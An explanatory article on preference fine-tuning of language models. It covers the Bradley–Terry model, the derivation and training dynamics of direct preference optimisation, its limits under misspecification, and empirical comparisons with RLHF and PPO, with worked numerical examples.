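# Preference fine-tuning: customising language models from pairwise human preferences

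## What is preference fine-tuning?

Preference fine-tuning trains a language model further on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response in each pair marked as better. Developers mostly use it to change how a model answers, for example its tone or style, when they can recognise a better answer more easily than they can specify one.

OpenAI's developer guide *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) contains a typical preference pair. A customer asks a support assistant when a gadget ordered last week will arrive. In one answer, the assistant greets the customer as an "awesome friend", promises to help, and asks for the order number or email address, with emojis throughout. The other answer is "Provide your order number for delivery status." The fictional company in the example, Good Vibes Corp, wants an enthusiastic assistant, so the data file marks the warm answer as preferred and the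 curt one as non-preferred. The assistant asks for much the same information in both, and some customers might like the curt answer more.

A training job takes hundreds or thousands of such pairs. For each pair, it computes the probability the model gives to each answer. It then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output) so that the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one than it was in the starting model. No one writes a rule about warmth, but if the preferred answers are consistently warmer, the tuned model should also write warmer replies to questions outside the file. However, the preferred answers here also share length and emojis, and nothing in the pairs separates those traits from the warmth the company wanted.

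### What the training changes

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, based on the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. For example, if a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, their product is 0.09. Their natural logs are about −0.69, −1.61 and −0.11, which add up to −2.41, the log of 0.09. This sum is the response's log-probability, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the response.

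In practice, we need to use log-probabilities because the probability of a whole response is usually tiny. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a total probability of roughly one in 10^30. Long responses therefore tend to have very low log-probabilities even when every word in them is unsurprising. A log-probability is not very informative by itself, so preference methods usually use the change in it during training.

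The older way to customise a model is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to reproduce example responses by raising their log-probability. With the gadget question, SFT would use the warm answer and ignore the curt one. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out two weaknesses of SFT. Its objective does not distinguish important errors, like made-up facts, from trivial ones, like picking a different synonym. It also trains the model to imitate every example in the data, including the bad ones. SFT can still be useful alongside preference training. OpenAI recommends running it first, on some of the preferred answers, and starting the preference job from the resulting model.

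In reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT), a model learns from scores on its own responses rather than from example answers. A grader, which may be a program or another model, assigns the scores, and training reinforces the behaviour that scored well. RFT therefore suits tasks where someone can define a measurable score.

All of these methods can move a model further than its owner intended. The usual measure of this drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far one probability distribution is from another. It can be estimated by sampling responses from the tuned model, calculating how many times more probable each one is under the tuned model than under the starting model, and averaging the natural logs of those ratios. The divergence is zero if the two models are identical, and 1 if the tuned model makes each of its responses about 2.7 times as likely as before. Stiennon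 and colleagues subtracted a KL penalty from the score their model was trained to maximise, both to discourage the model from collapsing into one kind of output and to keep its outputs close to the kind their scoring model was trained on.

Training also does not have to change all the weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA can learn two thin matrices, one 4,096 by 8 and one 8 by 4,096, and add their product to the frozen matrix. That leaves 65,536 numbers to train. For GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, *LoRA* (2021) reported up to 10,000 times fewer trainable numbers and a third of the GPU memory, with quality on par with or better than full fine-tuning. For LoRA, the AI company Thinking Machines advises a learning rate (the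 size of each training step) about ten times larger than for full fine-tuning, and warns that people often forget to change it.

### Why compare answers?

People often find it easier to judge which of two results is better than to produce a good one themselves. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to teach simulated robots and game-playing agents tasks that people can recognise but not necessarily demonstrate. It is hard to show a robot with many joints and a non-human body how to move, but easy to watch two clips of one or two seconds and pick the better one. Their contractors took 3 to 5 seconds over an average comparison. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) say that for text, too, relative judgements of quality are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Some comparisons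 are still slow. Choosing between two delivery messages takes a moment, but a lawyer might need most of an afternoon to choose between two long contracts.

For some qualities, there is also no single correct output. A question about a late parcel can have many good replies. SFT has to treat one of them as the target, whereas a preference pair only requires that one reply be better than another.

Asking people to mark each answer out of ten could run into problems that the statistician Ralph Bradley described in food research, in *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation* (1953). Tasters used different parts of the scale, and the gap between two samples could shrink when a third, better sample was added. Bradley quoted two food researchers who called such a scale a "rubber yardstick". He argued that where differences are small, a scoring scale may suggest a precision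 that the judges do not have. He also acknowledged the usual criticism of ranking, that it discards the size of the difference. Likewise, the gadget pair records that the warm answer won, but not by how much or why.

### The Bradley–Terry model

A pile of comparisons is not yet something a model can learn from. It takes an assumption about how choices relate to quality, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each item a score, and assumes that the chance of preferring one item to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then:

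P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

If A scores 3 and B scores 2, the gap is 1 and the chance of preferring A is about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 5 gives more than 99%. In practice, researchers start with the recorded choices and look for the scores that make those choices most probable.

Scores of 103 and 102 would also give 73%, so the scale has no natural zero. Stiennon and colleagues chose one by shifting their scores so that the human-written summaries in their data averaged 0. Rafailov and colleagues note that adding the same amount to the score of every reply to a prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, even if the amount differs between prompts. So comparing replies to the same prompt cannot establish that a reply to one question is better than a reply to a different question.

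In *Paired Comparisons* (1982), Bradley reported that the model usually fitted the food and consumer tests he had worked on. When it didn't, one of the items often had some characteristic that the others lacked. The model also implies that people almost never choose a much worse item, but raters sometimes press the wrong button by mistake. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, however obvious the comparison.

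Giving each item a single score is a stronger assumption, because it doesn't allow for people having different tastes. This problem appears in an early example from Bradley and his colleague Milton Terry, in which two tasters compared pork roasts from pigs on three diets. One taster chose the first diet in 1 of its 10 comparisons, and the other chose it in 7 of 10. Pooling their choices gives that diet a middling score that doesn't reflect either taster's preferences.

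### From taste tests to hosted jobs

Bradley and Terry published their model in 1952. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had proposed the same formula in 1929 for chess tournaments, and Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings that chess players use today. (A gap of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points.)

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) made comparisons work for modern neural networks. The researchers trained a reward model, which gives a behaviour a single score, to predict which clips people would prefer. They then used reinforcement learning to train the agent to score well on it. With about an hour of human feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip without a hand-written scoring rule. People judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the reward model scored the rest.

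Stiennon and colleagues, at OpenAI, applied the approach to summaries of Reddit posts and released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. Their raters preferred summaries from a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained by SFT alone, the figure was 43%. The models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries, and at 6.7 billion weights, length explained about a third of their advantage over SFT.

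The next step was general-purpose assistants. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues built InstructGPT from GPT-3 with the help of 40 contractors in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They ran SFT on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations, trained a reward model on rankings of responses to 33,000 prompts, and then used reinforcement learning on 31,000 more prompts that needed no human labels. Researchers call this sequence reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to the GPT-3 model with 175 billion.

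RLHF is laborious because it requires training several models and generating new text throughout the last stage. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In their tests on models of up to 6 billion weights, DPO did at least as well as existing methods.

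DPO is also much easier to sell as a service, because a job needs little more than a starting model and a file of pairs. In December 2024, OpenAI added "Preference Fine-Tuning" to its fine-tuning service at the same price per trained token as SFT (OpenAI, 2024). Microsoft announced a public preview of DPO on its Azure OpenAI Service the same month (stevesweetman, 2024, *Introducing New Fine-tuning Techniques and Capabilities in Azure OpenAI Service*). OpenAI has since begun to close its fine-tuning service, and according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, remaining customers can create new jobs only until 6 January 2027.

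### Goal, algorithm and product

The goal of learning from preferences, the algorithm used to do it, and the product a platform sells are easy to confuse. OpenAI's naming adds to the confusion, because its launch announcement called the product "Preference Fine-Tuning" and named DPO as its method, while its current documentation calls the job "DPO fine-tuning".

DPO is one way to train a model on preferences. RLHF is another, and Liu and colleagues describe several other algorithms that learn from rankings without reinforcement learning. Products that offer DPO usually support only some of its possible uses. OpenAI's hosted jobs, for example, accept only text and train only on single-turn conversations. These limits come from the service rather than from DPO. Similarly, a flaw in the DPO loss would not show that preferences are a poor source of training data.

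A customer's tuning job also differs greatly from the developer's own post-training, the training that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. Ouyang and colleagues started from GPT-3, which had learned to predict internet text and often failed to follow instructions. Their prompts covered many kinds of task, from brainstorming to summarising. Good Vibes Corp starts from GPT-4.1 mini, an assistant that already follows instructions and has its own style. The company's 500 pairs are all about customer support, and it uses 400 of them for training.

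The preferences also come from different people. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT reflects the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers. A customer's job adds the customer's preferences to those the developer has already trained in. The best-known results, including the 85% for InstructGPT, come from models that had no earlier preference training. They are good evidence that comparisons can change a model's behaviour a great deal, but a poor guide to how much a company will gain from using a few hundred pairs on a model that has already had preference training.

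## How does direct preference optimisation change a model?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same goal as RLHF, which is to produce a model whose responses earn high rewards but which stays close to the starting model. RLHF searches for this model by trial and error, whereas DPO uses an exact formula that gives the ideal model for any set of rewards. In reverse, the formula gives the rewards for which a given model would be ideal. Training can then adjust the model until those rewards fit the choices people made.

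### The objective

Take a single prompt, and suppose that every possible response y has a reward r(y), a number that is higher for responses people like more. Write π(y) for the probability that the model in training gives to response y. (The Greek letter pi stands for "policy", the usual name for a model in reinforcement learning.) Write π_ref(y) for the probability that the reference model gives to it, the reference model being a frozen copy of the model as it was before training. The objective is to choose π so as to maximise:

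average r(y) − β × KL(π from π_ref)

The objective averages over the responses that the model in training would write, and then over prompts. KL is the divergence from the previous section, and β (beta) sets how strongly the objective penalises drift. Since the KL divergence is itself an average of log ratios, the objective in effect gives each response a net score of r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). A response that has become 2.7 times as likely as before loses β points.

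Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The reference model gives the worse answer, with a reward of 0, 90% of the time and the better answer, with a reward of 1, 10% of the time. If the model doesn't change, its average reward is 0.1 and it has no penalty. If it switches entirely to the better answer, its reward is 1 but its KL divergence from the reference model is log(10), or about 2.3. The reward minus β times this divergence is −1.3 at β = 1, which is much worse than not changing, and 0.77 at β = 0.1, which is much better.

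### The ideal model

To find the best compromise, divide the objective by β and flip its sign. The task is now to minimise the average of:

log [ π(y) / (π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)) ]

This looks like a KL divergence between π and the expression in the denominator. It isn't quite one, because the denominator, summed over all responses, does not come to 1. Dividing by that sum, called Z, solves the problem. Z does not depend on π, so bringing it in shifts the objective by a constant and leaves the best π where it was. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The ideal model, π*, is therefore:

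π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The new probability of each response is its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the example, the factor for the common answer is 1 because its reward is 0. The factor for the rarer answer depends on β.

| β | Factor for the rarer answer, exp(1/β) | Its ideal probability (10% at the start) |
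|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 10.9% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 23.2% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 45.1% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.96% |

At β = 1, the rarer answer becomes more likely than it was, but it remains less likely than the common answer, even though people prefer it. Training adds the reward gap divided by β to the reference model's log-odds between two answers. The rarer answer starts with log-odds of log(1/9), or about −2.2, so with a reward gap of 1 it becomes the more likely one only if β is below about 0.455.

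Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue from this that DPO matches RLHF only if the ideal model gives the preferred answer the higher probability, and that a badly biased reference model leaves the two methods with different objectives. This seems too strong, because none of the algebra below requires the preferred answer to be more likely. But they are right about the practical risk, since DPO trains for improvement over the reference model, and a model that starts with a strong bias can improve a lot and still be biased.

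### From the ideal model to a loss

The formula is no use as it stands. Nobody knows the rewards, and Z is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 responses of 100 tokens alone. Rafailov and colleagues instead solved the formula for the reward, by taking logs and rearranging:

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

The first term on the right is the implicit reward, which is β times the log of the ratio between a response's new probability and its original one. In the example at β = 1, the rarer answer rose from 10% to 23.2%, which gives it an implicit reward of 0.84. The common answer fell from 90% to 76.8%, which gives it −0.16. The difference is 1, the same as the reward gap we started with.

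The term with Z is still unknown, but it is the same for every response to a given prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so the Z terms cancel. If w is the winning response and l the losing one:

P(w preferred to l) = σ( β log(π*(w)/π_ref(w)) − β log(π*(l)/π_ref(l)) )

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. The last step is to put the model in training, π, in the place of the ideal one, and to adjust its weights so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. For one pair, the loss to minimise is:

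loss = −log σ( β log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − β log(π(l)/π_ref(l)) )

The expression inside the sigmoid is the margin, the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. A training job averages the loss over its pairs.

For each pair, DPO uses four numbers, the log-probabilities of the two responses under the model being trained and the reference model. The model doesn't have to generate text during training. Because the reference model doesn't change, a developer can compute its two numbers for every pair in advance. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this halves peak memory use. Lambert adds that DPO is still learning a reward model, which people often miss. Anyone with the tuned and reference models can score a new response by comparing its probabilities under the two.

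### A worked training pair

Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −20 and the rejected one −18, so the rejected response is about 7.4 times as likely as the preferred one. After some training, the log-probabilities are −19 and −22.

| | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability before training | −20 | −18 |
| Log-probability after training | −19 | −22 |
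| Change | +1 | −4 |
| Implicit reward at β = 0.1 | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| Implicit reward at β = 1 | +1 | −4 |

Before training, the two models are identical, so both implicit rewards and the margin between them are zero. The predicted chance of preferring either response is 50%, and the loss is −log(0.5), or 0.693. Every DPO job starts at this loss, whatever its data or β.

After training, the preferred response has gained 5 units on the rejected one. At β = 0.1, the margin is 0.5, the predicted preference is 62%, and the loss is 0.474. At β = 1, the margin is 5, the predicted preference is 99.3%, and the loss is about 0.007. The model has changed by the same amount in both cases, but most of the initial loss remains at the lower β and almost none at the higher one.

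The loss depends only on the 5 units, so it would be the same if both responses had become less likely and the rejected one had fallen 5 units further. The loss can also fall while the rejected response remains more likely than the preferred one. If the log-probabilities had moved only to −19.5 for the preferred response and −18.5 for the rejected one, the loss at β = 0.1 would have dropped to 0.644, but the rejected response would still be 2.7 times as likely.

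Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, define a measure of accuracy that matches what the loss rewards. It counts how often the preferred response's probability, relative to the other response's, is higher under the tuned model than under the reference model. The pair at −19.5 and −18.5 counts as a success. Wills and colleagues warn that a high score on this measure does not show that the model now writes better responses, and the same caution applies to a falling loss curve.

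### What each training step does

Training changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For one pair, the step is proportional to:

β × σ(implicit reward of l − implicit reward of w) × (gradient of log π(w) − gradient of log π(l))

The gradient of log π(w) is the direction in which a small change to the weights most increases the log-probability of the preferred response. The final bracket therefore raises the preferred response and lowers the rejected one. The middle factor is a weight between 0 and 1, which Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of a course on RLHF, labels "how wrong". It is close to 1 if the implicit reward puts the pair firmly in the wrong order, and close to 0 if it puts the pair firmly in the right order. (Readers who check the DPO paper should use the gradient in its main text, because an appendix has the sign inside the sigmoid reversed.)

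In the worked pair, the weight starts at 0.5. After training, it falls to 0.38 at β = 0.1 and 0.007 at β = 1. If training on other pairs had instead moved this pair 5 units in the wrong direction, its weight at β = 1 would be 0.993. Training therefore shifts towards the pairs that the model still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that without the weight, the model can degenerate.

The weight also explains why a high β keeps the model close to where it started. To predict a preference with 99% confidence, the margin has to reach 4.6. At β = 1, the gap between the two log-probabilities has to change by 4.6, which shifts the odds between the responses by a factor of 99. At β = 0.1, the gap has to change by 46, which shifts the odds by a factor of about 10^20. OpenAI explains in its guide that a larger β makes the loss saturate at smaller probability differences, which leads to smaller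 weight updates.

That does not hold for the first steps, however, because β also multiplies the whole expression. The table shows the size of the push (β times the weight) as the gap grows.

| Change in the gap so far | Push at β = 0.1 | Push at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.045 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.00005 |

A higher β gives the pair a stronger initial push, but one that disappears sooner. At a low β, the push hardly fades. The difference in initial strength matters less than the table suggests, because many optimisers, including the one Rafailov and colleagues used by default, rescale each step by the size of recent gradients. They set β to 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

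### How firmly does beta hold the model?

If people disagree about a pair, training has a stopping point. Suppose 73% of raters choose w. The loss is lowest when the model predicts 73%, which corresponds to a margin of 1. A larger margin would raise the loss on the 27% of labels that favour the other response by more than it lowered the loss on the rest. At this margin, the gap between the log-probabilities has changed by 1 if β = 1 and by 10 if β = 0.1, which matches the formula for the ideal model.

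But if w wins every time, a larger margin always gives a lower loss, so there is no stopping point. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that the optimum then gives the rejected response a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. They add that a small sample of raters can easily be unanimous by chance. If 80% of people would choose w, three raters will all choose it about half the time.

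A typical training file contains one label per pair, so every pair looks unanimous. Similar pairs with conflicting labels can act somewhat like a split vote, because one set of weights has to fit them all. In the Good Vibes Corp file, though, the warm answer always beats the curt one, so no conflict limits how far training pushes the model. For a job like this, the model stops changing mostly because training ends, so the number of passes through the data and the learning rate may matter as much as β.

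This conflicts with a common description of β as the setting that fixes how far the model moves. Lambert calls DPO's final KL distance "static", meaning that the data and β determine it in advance. That holds where the labels are mixed enough for a finite optimum to exist. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) states more carefully that the KL constraint applies only at the optimal solution, not before training reaches it.

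Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed a different loss, identity preference optimisation (IPO), that does have a stopping point. For each pair, it penalises the squared distance between the change in the gap and a target of 1/(2β). At β = 0.1 the target is 5, which is exactly the change in the worked pair, so widening the gap further would raise the loss.

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, raise another objection, which also applies to IPO. Training can nearly always reduce both losses by moving the model away from the reference model, even on prompts where the reference model was already right. Suppose 75% of people prefer a warm answer to a curt one, and the reference model already gives the warm one 75% of the time. The preferences imply a reward gap of log(3), and at β = 1 the ideal model multiplies the existing odds of 3 to 1 by another 3, so it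 gives the warm answer 90% of the time.

That is a fault if the goal is a model whose answers reflect the spread of human preferences, as Hu and colleagues want. It is an improvement under the DPO objective, which rewards giving the more popular answer more often. A company that wants every reply to be warm won't mind, but the change should concern anyone who wants a model to keep giving varied answers. Changing β doesn't help much, because a single value applies to good and bad prompts alike.

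### What Theorem 1 guarantees

It may seem that DPO gives something up by forcing rewards into the form β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Rafailov and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that it does not. They call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, since that amount affects neither the predicted choices nor the ideal model. The theorem is that every class of equivalent rewards consistent with the Bradley–Terry model contains one that DPO can express. (It also covers the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to longer rankings.)

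To prove this, we take any reward r(y) and subtract β log Z. The result is in the same class as r(y), because Z depends only on the prompt. By the rearranged formula above, it also equals β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)), which is the required form. Each class contains only one reward of this form. In the two-answer example at β = 1, rewards of 0 and 1 and rewards of 100 and 101 both reduce to −0.16 and 0.84.

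The theorem requires β to be above zero and the reference model to give every response a nonzero probability. The second condition is easy to meet in principle, but Raheja and Pochhi caution that the implicit reward is poorly calibrated where the reference probability is small. A tiny absolute change in probability can then produce a very large ratio.

The theorem is about which rewards DPO can express, and it doesn't follow that a training job will find the right one. For that, three further assumptions are needed:

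- The model is unrestricted. The derivation assumes a "general non-parametric policy class", that is, a model that can set the probability of each response independently of all the others.
- There is enough data to pin down the preferences.
- The preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model.

Wills and colleagues separate the errors that arise when each of these fails. A more flexible model reduces the first kind and more data reduces the second, but neither reduces the third. As an example of the third, suppose people prefer A to B 73% of the time, and B to C 73% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, each preference implies a score gap of 1, so A must score 2 higher than C, and people should choose A over C 88% of the time. If they choose A only 73% of the time, no set of scores can fit all three preferences. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting scores predict 66% for A over B,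 66% for B over C and 80% for A over C.

These preferences are rational and contain no cycles, and the fitted scores rank the three answers correctly. But the loss stays above its theoretical minimum however large the model is. Wills and colleagues measure the misfit by adding up the log-odds around each such triangle, which gives zero if Bradley–Terry holds, and averaging the squares of these sums. They also prove that the shortfall in their measure of accuracy is at most the square root of twice the excess loss. An excess of 0.005, for example, lowers that measure by at most 10 percentage points. A modest misfit therefore does limited damage, at least to the ordering of the pairs.

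### When the model is restricted

The assumption of an unrestricted model is false for every real language model. Even a model with billions of weights has far fewer weights than there are possible prompts and responses, so a change that makes one response more likely will change others too. According to *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025), the true reward usually lies outside the set of implicit rewards that the model can express. DPO then selects the reward in that set that best matches the preference probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The result can therefore depend on which comparisons were collected, even if every label is correct.

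Their example has three answers, called best, good and worst, with rewards of 3, 2 and 1. The model has a single adjustable number, t, and the answers' probabilities are proportional to exp(−t), exp(t) and 1, respectively. At the start t is 0, so each answer has a probability of one third. Raising t makes the good answer more likely but unavoidably makes the best one less likely.

If nearly all of the comparisons are between good and worst, training raises t because people prefer good, and the best answer loses probability even though it never lost a comparison. If nearly all of them are between best and good, training lowers t and the best answer gains probability. Gopalan and colleagues prove their results for large β, where an approximation they rely on is accurate, but this example can be solved exactly at β = 1. The table shows the extreme case in which the file contains only one kind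 of pair.

| | Start | Only good against worst | Only best against good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best (reward 3) | 33% | 9% | 51% |
| Good (reward 2) | 33% | 67% | 19% |
| Worst (reward 1) | 33% | 24% | 31% |
| Average reward | 2.00 | 1.85 | 2.20 |

In the middle column, DPO has made the model worse than it was before training. This happens even though the labels follow Bradley–Terry exactly, the data is unlimited, the optimiser finds the true minimum of the loss, and the starting model gave all three answers a reasonable probability. RLHF with an accurate reward model could not end up below 2.00, because it can always leave the model unchanged.

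A model with one adjustable number is far simpler than a language model, and the example doesn't show how often this happens in practice. LoRA restricts the model further, so it might make the problem worse, but Gopalan and colleagues used full fine-tuning in their experiments. They tested a modified method, AuxDPO, which gives every response in the training file an extra adjustable number to absorb the part of the reward that the model cannot express. A penalty keeps these numbers from absorbing anything else, and they are not used after training.

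They trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. DPO lowered accuracy in some subjects, including law (from 27% to 24%) and history (from 38% to 33%). One would expect these results if misspecification were a real problem, although AuxDPO's extra numbers could also be helping for some other reason. When the training pairs came from MMLU-Pro itself, with correct answers preferred to incorrect ones, DPO reached 46.6%, higher than AuxDPO trained on UltraFeedback, and AuxDPO reached 52.0%.

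## How does it compare with training a separate reward model?

RLHF and DPO can learn from the same preference pairs, and both are designed to produce the same ideal model. RLHF is slower and harder to run, but it also produces a reward model that can score new answers from any source. RLHF has beaten DPO in most comparisons since 2024, though sometimes by a small margin.

### The RLHF pipeline

RLHF usually follows SFT, as it did for InstructGPT. The model writes two or more answers to each prompt, and people, or sometimes another model, choose the best one. The developer trains a reward model on these choices, then uses reinforcement learning to make the language model write answers that the reward model scores highly.

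The reward model is usually a modified copy of the language model. A language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, and its last layer turns that list into a probability for every possible next token. The developer replaces this layer with a scoring head, which turns the representation of a complete answer into a single number. Training then minimises the Bradley–Terry loss:

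loss = −log σ( r(w) − r(l) )

Here r(w) and r(l) are the scores of the winning and losing answers. DPO uses the same loss but replaces these scores with implicit rewards.

The reinforcement learning usually uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI researchers published in 2017. In each round, the language model writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO subtracts the penalty for drift, leaving the net score described in the previous section. Suppose the net score is 1.1 for a reply about a late parcel.

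That number means little by itself, because some prompts get high scores whatever the model writes. PPO therefore trains another network, the value model, to predict the net score from the prompt and the text so far. If the value model predicted 0.6, the reply scored 0.5 higher than expected, a difference called the advantage. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely.

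"Proximal" refers to a limit on each update. The advantages describe answers the model has just written, so they become unreliable as the model changes. PPO therefore stops rewarding increases in a token's probability beyond a set proportion, commonly 20%. For example, if a token's probability was 0.30 at the start of the round, PPO doesn't reward raising it above 0.36. The model then writes new answers, and the process repeats.

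### What each method needs and leaves behind

PPO can need four models in memory: the language model being trained, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. If each has 7 billion weights stored in two bytes each, the weights alone take up 56 GB. DPO needs 28 GB for two models, or 14 GB if the developer computes the reference log-probabilities in advance. Both methods need more memory for the training itself. PPO also has to generate text during training, which is usually slow.

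| | Reward model and PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Models in memory during the final stage | Up to four | Two, or one |
| Text generation during training | Throughout | None |
| Use of prompts without preference labels | Yes | No |
| What it takes to score a new answer | The reward model | The tuned model and the reference model |
| Can the developer test the scorer before tuning the language model? | Yes | No |

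The last row matters because a reward model can learn to favour the wrong qualities in an answer. A developer can test a separate reward model on pairs left out of training, and check whether it simply prefers longer answers, before using it to train a language model. With DPO, the scorer forms only as the language model is trained, so these checks can't be done beforehand.

Doing well on such a test doesn't guarantee a better language model, however. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained one reward model on a single dataset and another on a mixture. The mixture-trained model scored 79.8 on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, while the other scored 61.0. But PPO with the mixture-trained model produced a slightly worse language model, which averaged 61.6 across the researchers' benchmarks, compared with 62.2 when they used the other reward model.

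An implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so one can read off each token's share. This does not necessarily make the reward easier to inspect, because DPO training constrains only the total. A reward of 0.5 could come from one good sentence or from small amounts spread over a hundred tokens, and the loss would be the same. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* that these shares may reflect formatting or other accidents of the training data rather than the quality of each step.

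### DPO's original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO in 2023, on models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the most controlled test, a small model continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier's score for positivity served as the true reward. DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO for the same drift from the reference model, even when PPO could use the classifier directly. Both methods optimise the same objective, so PPO with the true reward would have at least matched DPO if it had optimised perfectly. The result suggests that PPO fell well short of the optimum in these runs.

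The second test used summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4, then a leading OpenAI model, rated DPO's summaries better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time.

GPT-4's choices in that direct comparison depended on the prompt. When asked only which summary better covered the important points, GPT-4 chose DPO's 47% of the time. When also asked which was more concise, it chose DPO's 54% of the time, which was closer to the human result. The researchers used the second prompt for their main results because, with the first, GPT-4 favoured long, repetitive summaries more than people did. This sensitivity to the prompt makes the 4-point lead over PPO look unreliable.

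The models were also tested on news articles, which neither had seen in preference training. DPO's win rate against the human-written summaries was 0.36 and PPO's was 0.26. DPO's lead over PPO was larger here, although both models lost to the human-written summaries most of the time.

The dialogue experiments had no effective PPO model to compare with DPO. The researchers tried a publicly available one but couldn't find a setting at which it beat the untuned base model. They instead used the best of 128 sampled answers as a rough stand-in for PPO, and DPO did about as well or better.

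These experiments established that DPO worked and was much simpler. They are weaker evidence that it was better than PPO, since they don't show what a well-tuned PPO could do.

### Later contests between DPO and PPO

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, investigated why PPO did so poorly in academic tests. They trained a model with 34 billion weights on APPS, a set of programming problems. After SFT, the model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems within five attempts. PPO with a small batch size reduced this to 18.0%. With rescaled advantages, larger batches and a reference model that slowly followed the model in training, PPO reached 44.4%. So anyone who tried PPO only with the small-batch settings would have concluded that it made the model worse.

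PPO tuned this way did better than DPO on a dialogue dataset, using a model with 7 billion weights. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, and called the other 28% ties.

The most striking result came from CodeContests, a harder set of programming problems. PPO solved 22.4%, the SFT model 15.2% and DPO none. The DPO model often wrote meaningless fragments of code. However, PPO's rewards here came from running the code against test cases, not from a learned reward model. The result is good evidence for using reinforcement learning where a program can check the answer, but we can't infer from it whether PPO would have a similar lead with a reward model fitted to people's preferences about tone.

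Ivison and colleagues ran a comparison closer to ordinary preference tuning. They started from Tülu 2, an open model with 13 billion weights that had already been through SFT, and trained it with each method on five preference datasets, using the same labelled pairs for both. PPO's reward model was the same size as the language model. PPO's average score over 11 benchmarks was higher for all five datasets, but the mean difference was only 0.7 points.

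| Category | PPO's average lead over DPO (points) |
|---|---|
| Coding | +2.9 |
| Safety | +2.3 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 |
| Instruction following | +0.1 |
| Factuality | −0.1 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 |

PPO's lead on safety comes almost entirely from one dataset, collected from volunteers on the Chatbot Arena website. Training on this dataset lowered the model's safety score, but by 12 points less with PPO than with DPO. On the other four datasets, PPO scored an average of 0.2 points lower than DPO on safety.

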